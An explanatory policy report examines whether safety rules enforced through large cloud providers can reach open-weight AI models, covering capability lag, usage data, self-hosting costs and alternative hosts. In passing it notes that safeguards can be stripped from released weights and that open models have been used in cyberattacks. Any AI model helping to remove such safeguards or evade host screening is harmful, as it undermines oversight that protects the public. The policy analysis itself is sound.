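Microsoft could lock thieves out of OpenAI's models because it ran them itself. No company has that power over every copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The developer can't recall the copies, and a cloud company can block only those on its own machines. A safety rule for the large clouds would therefore not cover some AI use. How much that matters depends on how capable the downloadable models are and where people run them.

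### How far open-weight models lag

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The difference in scores was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was around three months in October 2025, according to the findings listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

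Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On this measure, the lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

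These figures probably understate the lag. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Developers can also train models to do well on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

For safety rules, how far open-weight models lag in dangerous abilities matters more than how far they lag in general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and almost seven months earlier on the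 networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, used Epoch AI's index to measure Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

The chairmen of two US House committees are more alarmed. In a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding from September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's American developer had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But five months is close to six, and Barry's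 estimate of the lag is longer. The lag may have changed less than the danger of the models that Chinese developers can now match.

### How much people use them

The most detailed public data on model use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, 53% of the total. The other three were American and processed 19 trillion.

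This ranking sorts models by country, not by whether their weights are public, but the top four models came from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent, which have all published weights. Those four processed 49% of the tokens, so open-weight models probably handled about half of OpenRouter's traffic. The share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later, according to an OpenRouter study cited in Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026).

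OpenRouter is a poor guide to overall AI use. Its figures understate the use of closed models because they leave out ChatGPT, other consumer apps, and requests sent directly to a model developer or cloud provider. They also understate the use of open-weight models because they leave out those that companies run on their own machines. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* points out that OpenRouter's customers tend to be independent developers and start-ups that watch their costs.

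Counting tokens also favours cheap models. Sinolytics gives output prices per million tokens of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. If customers spent the same amount on each, DeepSeek's model would produce 99% of the tokens. Shares of spending on OpenRouter are quite different from shares of tokens. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that in the largest category, writing software, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1%. The article appeared on a Chinese state website, whose publisher has no obvious reason to exaggerate the American lead.

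Companies that specialise in hosting can be larger than OpenRouter. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American host Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. That would be more than 280 trillion a week. But the Fireworks figure comes from the company's announcement of a funding round, and the OpenAI figure was almost five months old and excluded ChatGPT.

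The House investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer support, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Airbnb's assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 interactions a day. It runs on machines belonging to service providers in the United States (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one. Alibaba therefore has no Airbnb account to suspend, but an American rule for hosts could apply to the assistant because of where it runs.

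The chairmen want to reduce American dependence on Chinese technology. They chose three companies as illustrations, so their report can't show how common the practice is. They acknowledge that much of it is hard to trace, because a company can adapt and rename a model before building it into a product.

The share of all AI use that a rule on the large clouds would miss because of open-weight models is

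missed share = open-weight share of use × fraction of that use outside the large clouds

Nobody has published the share of open-weight model use that runs outside the large clouds. If that share is half, and open-weight models account for half of all use, as they probably do on OpenRouter, a rule enforced through the large clouds would miss 25% of all use. If open-weight models account for a tenth of all use, the rule would miss 5%. Closed models on machines that belong to SpaceX or CoreWeave would add to either figure.

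### Chips for one user and for a million

An open-weight model is useful outside the large clouds only to someone who has the hardware. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Its weights are in a 4-bit format, as NVIDIA notes in its catalogue, so each parameter takes up about half a byte:

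memory = 2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The chip-rental company Thunder Compute gives a slightly higher figure of 1.56 terabytes, presumably because some parts of the model need more precision. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would take 20 chips. Nvidia's newer B200 has 192 gigabytes, so they would take nine. B200s usually come in servers of eight, so the practical minimum is two servers, or 16 chips. The spare memory holds the text the model is working on.

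If a B200 costs $50,000, including its share of the server, or $5 an hour to rent, sixteen would cost $800,000 to buy or about $58,000 a month to rent. One person who needed 20,000 output tokens a day could instead get them through Moonshot's API for about $9 a month, at $15 per million, plus a charge for input tokens.

A million such people would need 20 billion tokens a day, or about 231,000 a second. If peak use is three times the average, the service has to produce almost 700,000 tokens a second. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second when serving many people at once, the service needs about 700 chips. If the users ran agents that needed 100 times as many tokens, it would need about 70,000.

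| Use of Kimi K3 | B200 chips | Cost to buy | Rent per month | Rent per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 16 | $800,000 | $58,000 | $58,000 |
| A million people, 20,000 tokens a day each | 700 | $35 million | $2.6 million | $2.60 |
| A million people with agents, 2 million tokens a day each | 70,000 | $3.5 billion | $256 million | $256 |

The figure in the first row depends mostly on the model's size, while the figures in the other two would halve if each chip could produce twice as many tokens. The differences are still large enough to show who needs a cloud. A medium-sized company can afford two servers and share them among its staff. A chat service for a million people needs a professional data centre, but a specialist cloud could supply its 700 chips. The third service would need roughly half the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, and very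 few companies could provide that. A rule on the large clouds would therefore catch mass services more often than small ones, but it could miss a popular chatbot that runs on a specialist cloud.

Smaller models need far less hardware. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has a trillion parameters and runs on about eight H100s, which fit in one server, according to ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6*. It scores slightly above GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

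### Who else can host a model

Specialist clouds are the easiest alternative for most customers. Some, like CoreWeave, rent out chips, while others, like Fireworks, sell access to models they have already installed. Epoch AI tested Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks and another Chinese model through Together, a similar company. Hosts that sell model access can see which model a customer is using and can screen requests, much as Amazon can on Bedrock. Governments could apply the same rule to them as to Amazon, but would have to cover many more companies.

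Chinese clouds are outside the reach of American rules but have far fewer chips than American ones. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The founder was raising money and had a reason to stress the shortage. Still, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had the equivalent of about a million H100 chips at the end of 2025, well below what OpenAI alone was using. Chinese clouds could take on many small foreign customers but could not have replaced the machines behind ChatGPT.

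State-backed data centres are harder to assess. Most categories in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* are companies, and the one for China does not measure government ownership. The House chairmen say leading Chinese developers receive subsidised computing power and money from state investment funds. A government can impose safety conditions directly on a data centre it owns, but other governments have little influence over it.

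Rules for hosts don't cover a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, just as they don't cover Google in its own data centres. Such deployments typically have few users because they serve one company's staff or customers, though a company the size of Meta could serve billions of people this way.

Epoch AI notes that the large clouds all offer open-weight models through their own services, alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On these services, a cloud provider could apply the same identity checks and screening to Moonshot's Kimi as to Anthropic's Claude. For Kimi, only the cloud provider could do this, because Moonshot has no part in the transaction. If a customer installs Kimi on rented bare machines instead, the provider normally can't tell which model is running.

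### How long control lasts

Some people think safety rules need to cover only the most capable models and the services with the most users, because the most serious risks appear there first. AISI's tests support part of this view. The best models for cyberattacks have consistently been closed, and AISI treats the time open-weight models take to catch up as time for defenders with access to the closed models to prepare. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

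Others object that a few months is too short to be worth much. AISI notes that once a model's weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model, and people can remove its safeguards. Old capabilities also become cheaper. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Attackers also don't need the best model. The House chairmen cite reports that someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026 with a Chinese open-source tool that used a DeepSeek model.

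Both sides can accept the same four-month lag and still disagree about its value. A rule on closed models would always cover the newest abilities, but each one for only four months, until open-weight models catch up. That delay is most useful when defenders can act quickly. A software company can often fix a flaw within four months, though its customers may be slow to install the fix. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Four months would help much less against a model that made it easier to produce a biological weapon, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

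Open release also helps defenders. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its head argues that a system that stops one attack can then fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this argument overstated because a criminal group can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

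The lag could change. The House chairmen attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation, and if they are right, hosts could lengthen the lag by making closed models' answers harder to copy. The Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would also lengthen the lag outside China. But Amazon's release of Ergo shows that capable open-weight models don't come only from Chinese companies.

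A further objection is that strict rules would push customers towards hosts that apply none. The best evidence for this is about prices. When Tencent and Nvidia began offering free versions of their models in 2026, OpenRouter's users moved to them so readily that its total traffic rose by about 150% in one week, according to Sinolytics. People who switch that easily to save money might also switch to avoid a burdensome check. But many of them were small developers, and a bank or an airline would have to test a new model and a new host before moving. A single identity check would probably not make such a company switch, though a rule that delayed every new model by months might.

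Customers have the strongest incentive to switch models when a rule covers only closed ones. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly leaves out open-weight models. If the large clouds had to apply the same conditions to both kinds, customers could not avoid them by switching from a closed model like Claude to an open-weight one like Kimi on the same cloud, but they could by running Kimi outside the large clouds.

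The House chairmen propose putting some duties on customers instead. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. These duties could cover a contractor that runs Kimi on its own two servers, which no rule for cloud providers would. But they would depend on customers reporting accurately, and would do little to stop someone who downloads a model to commit a crime.
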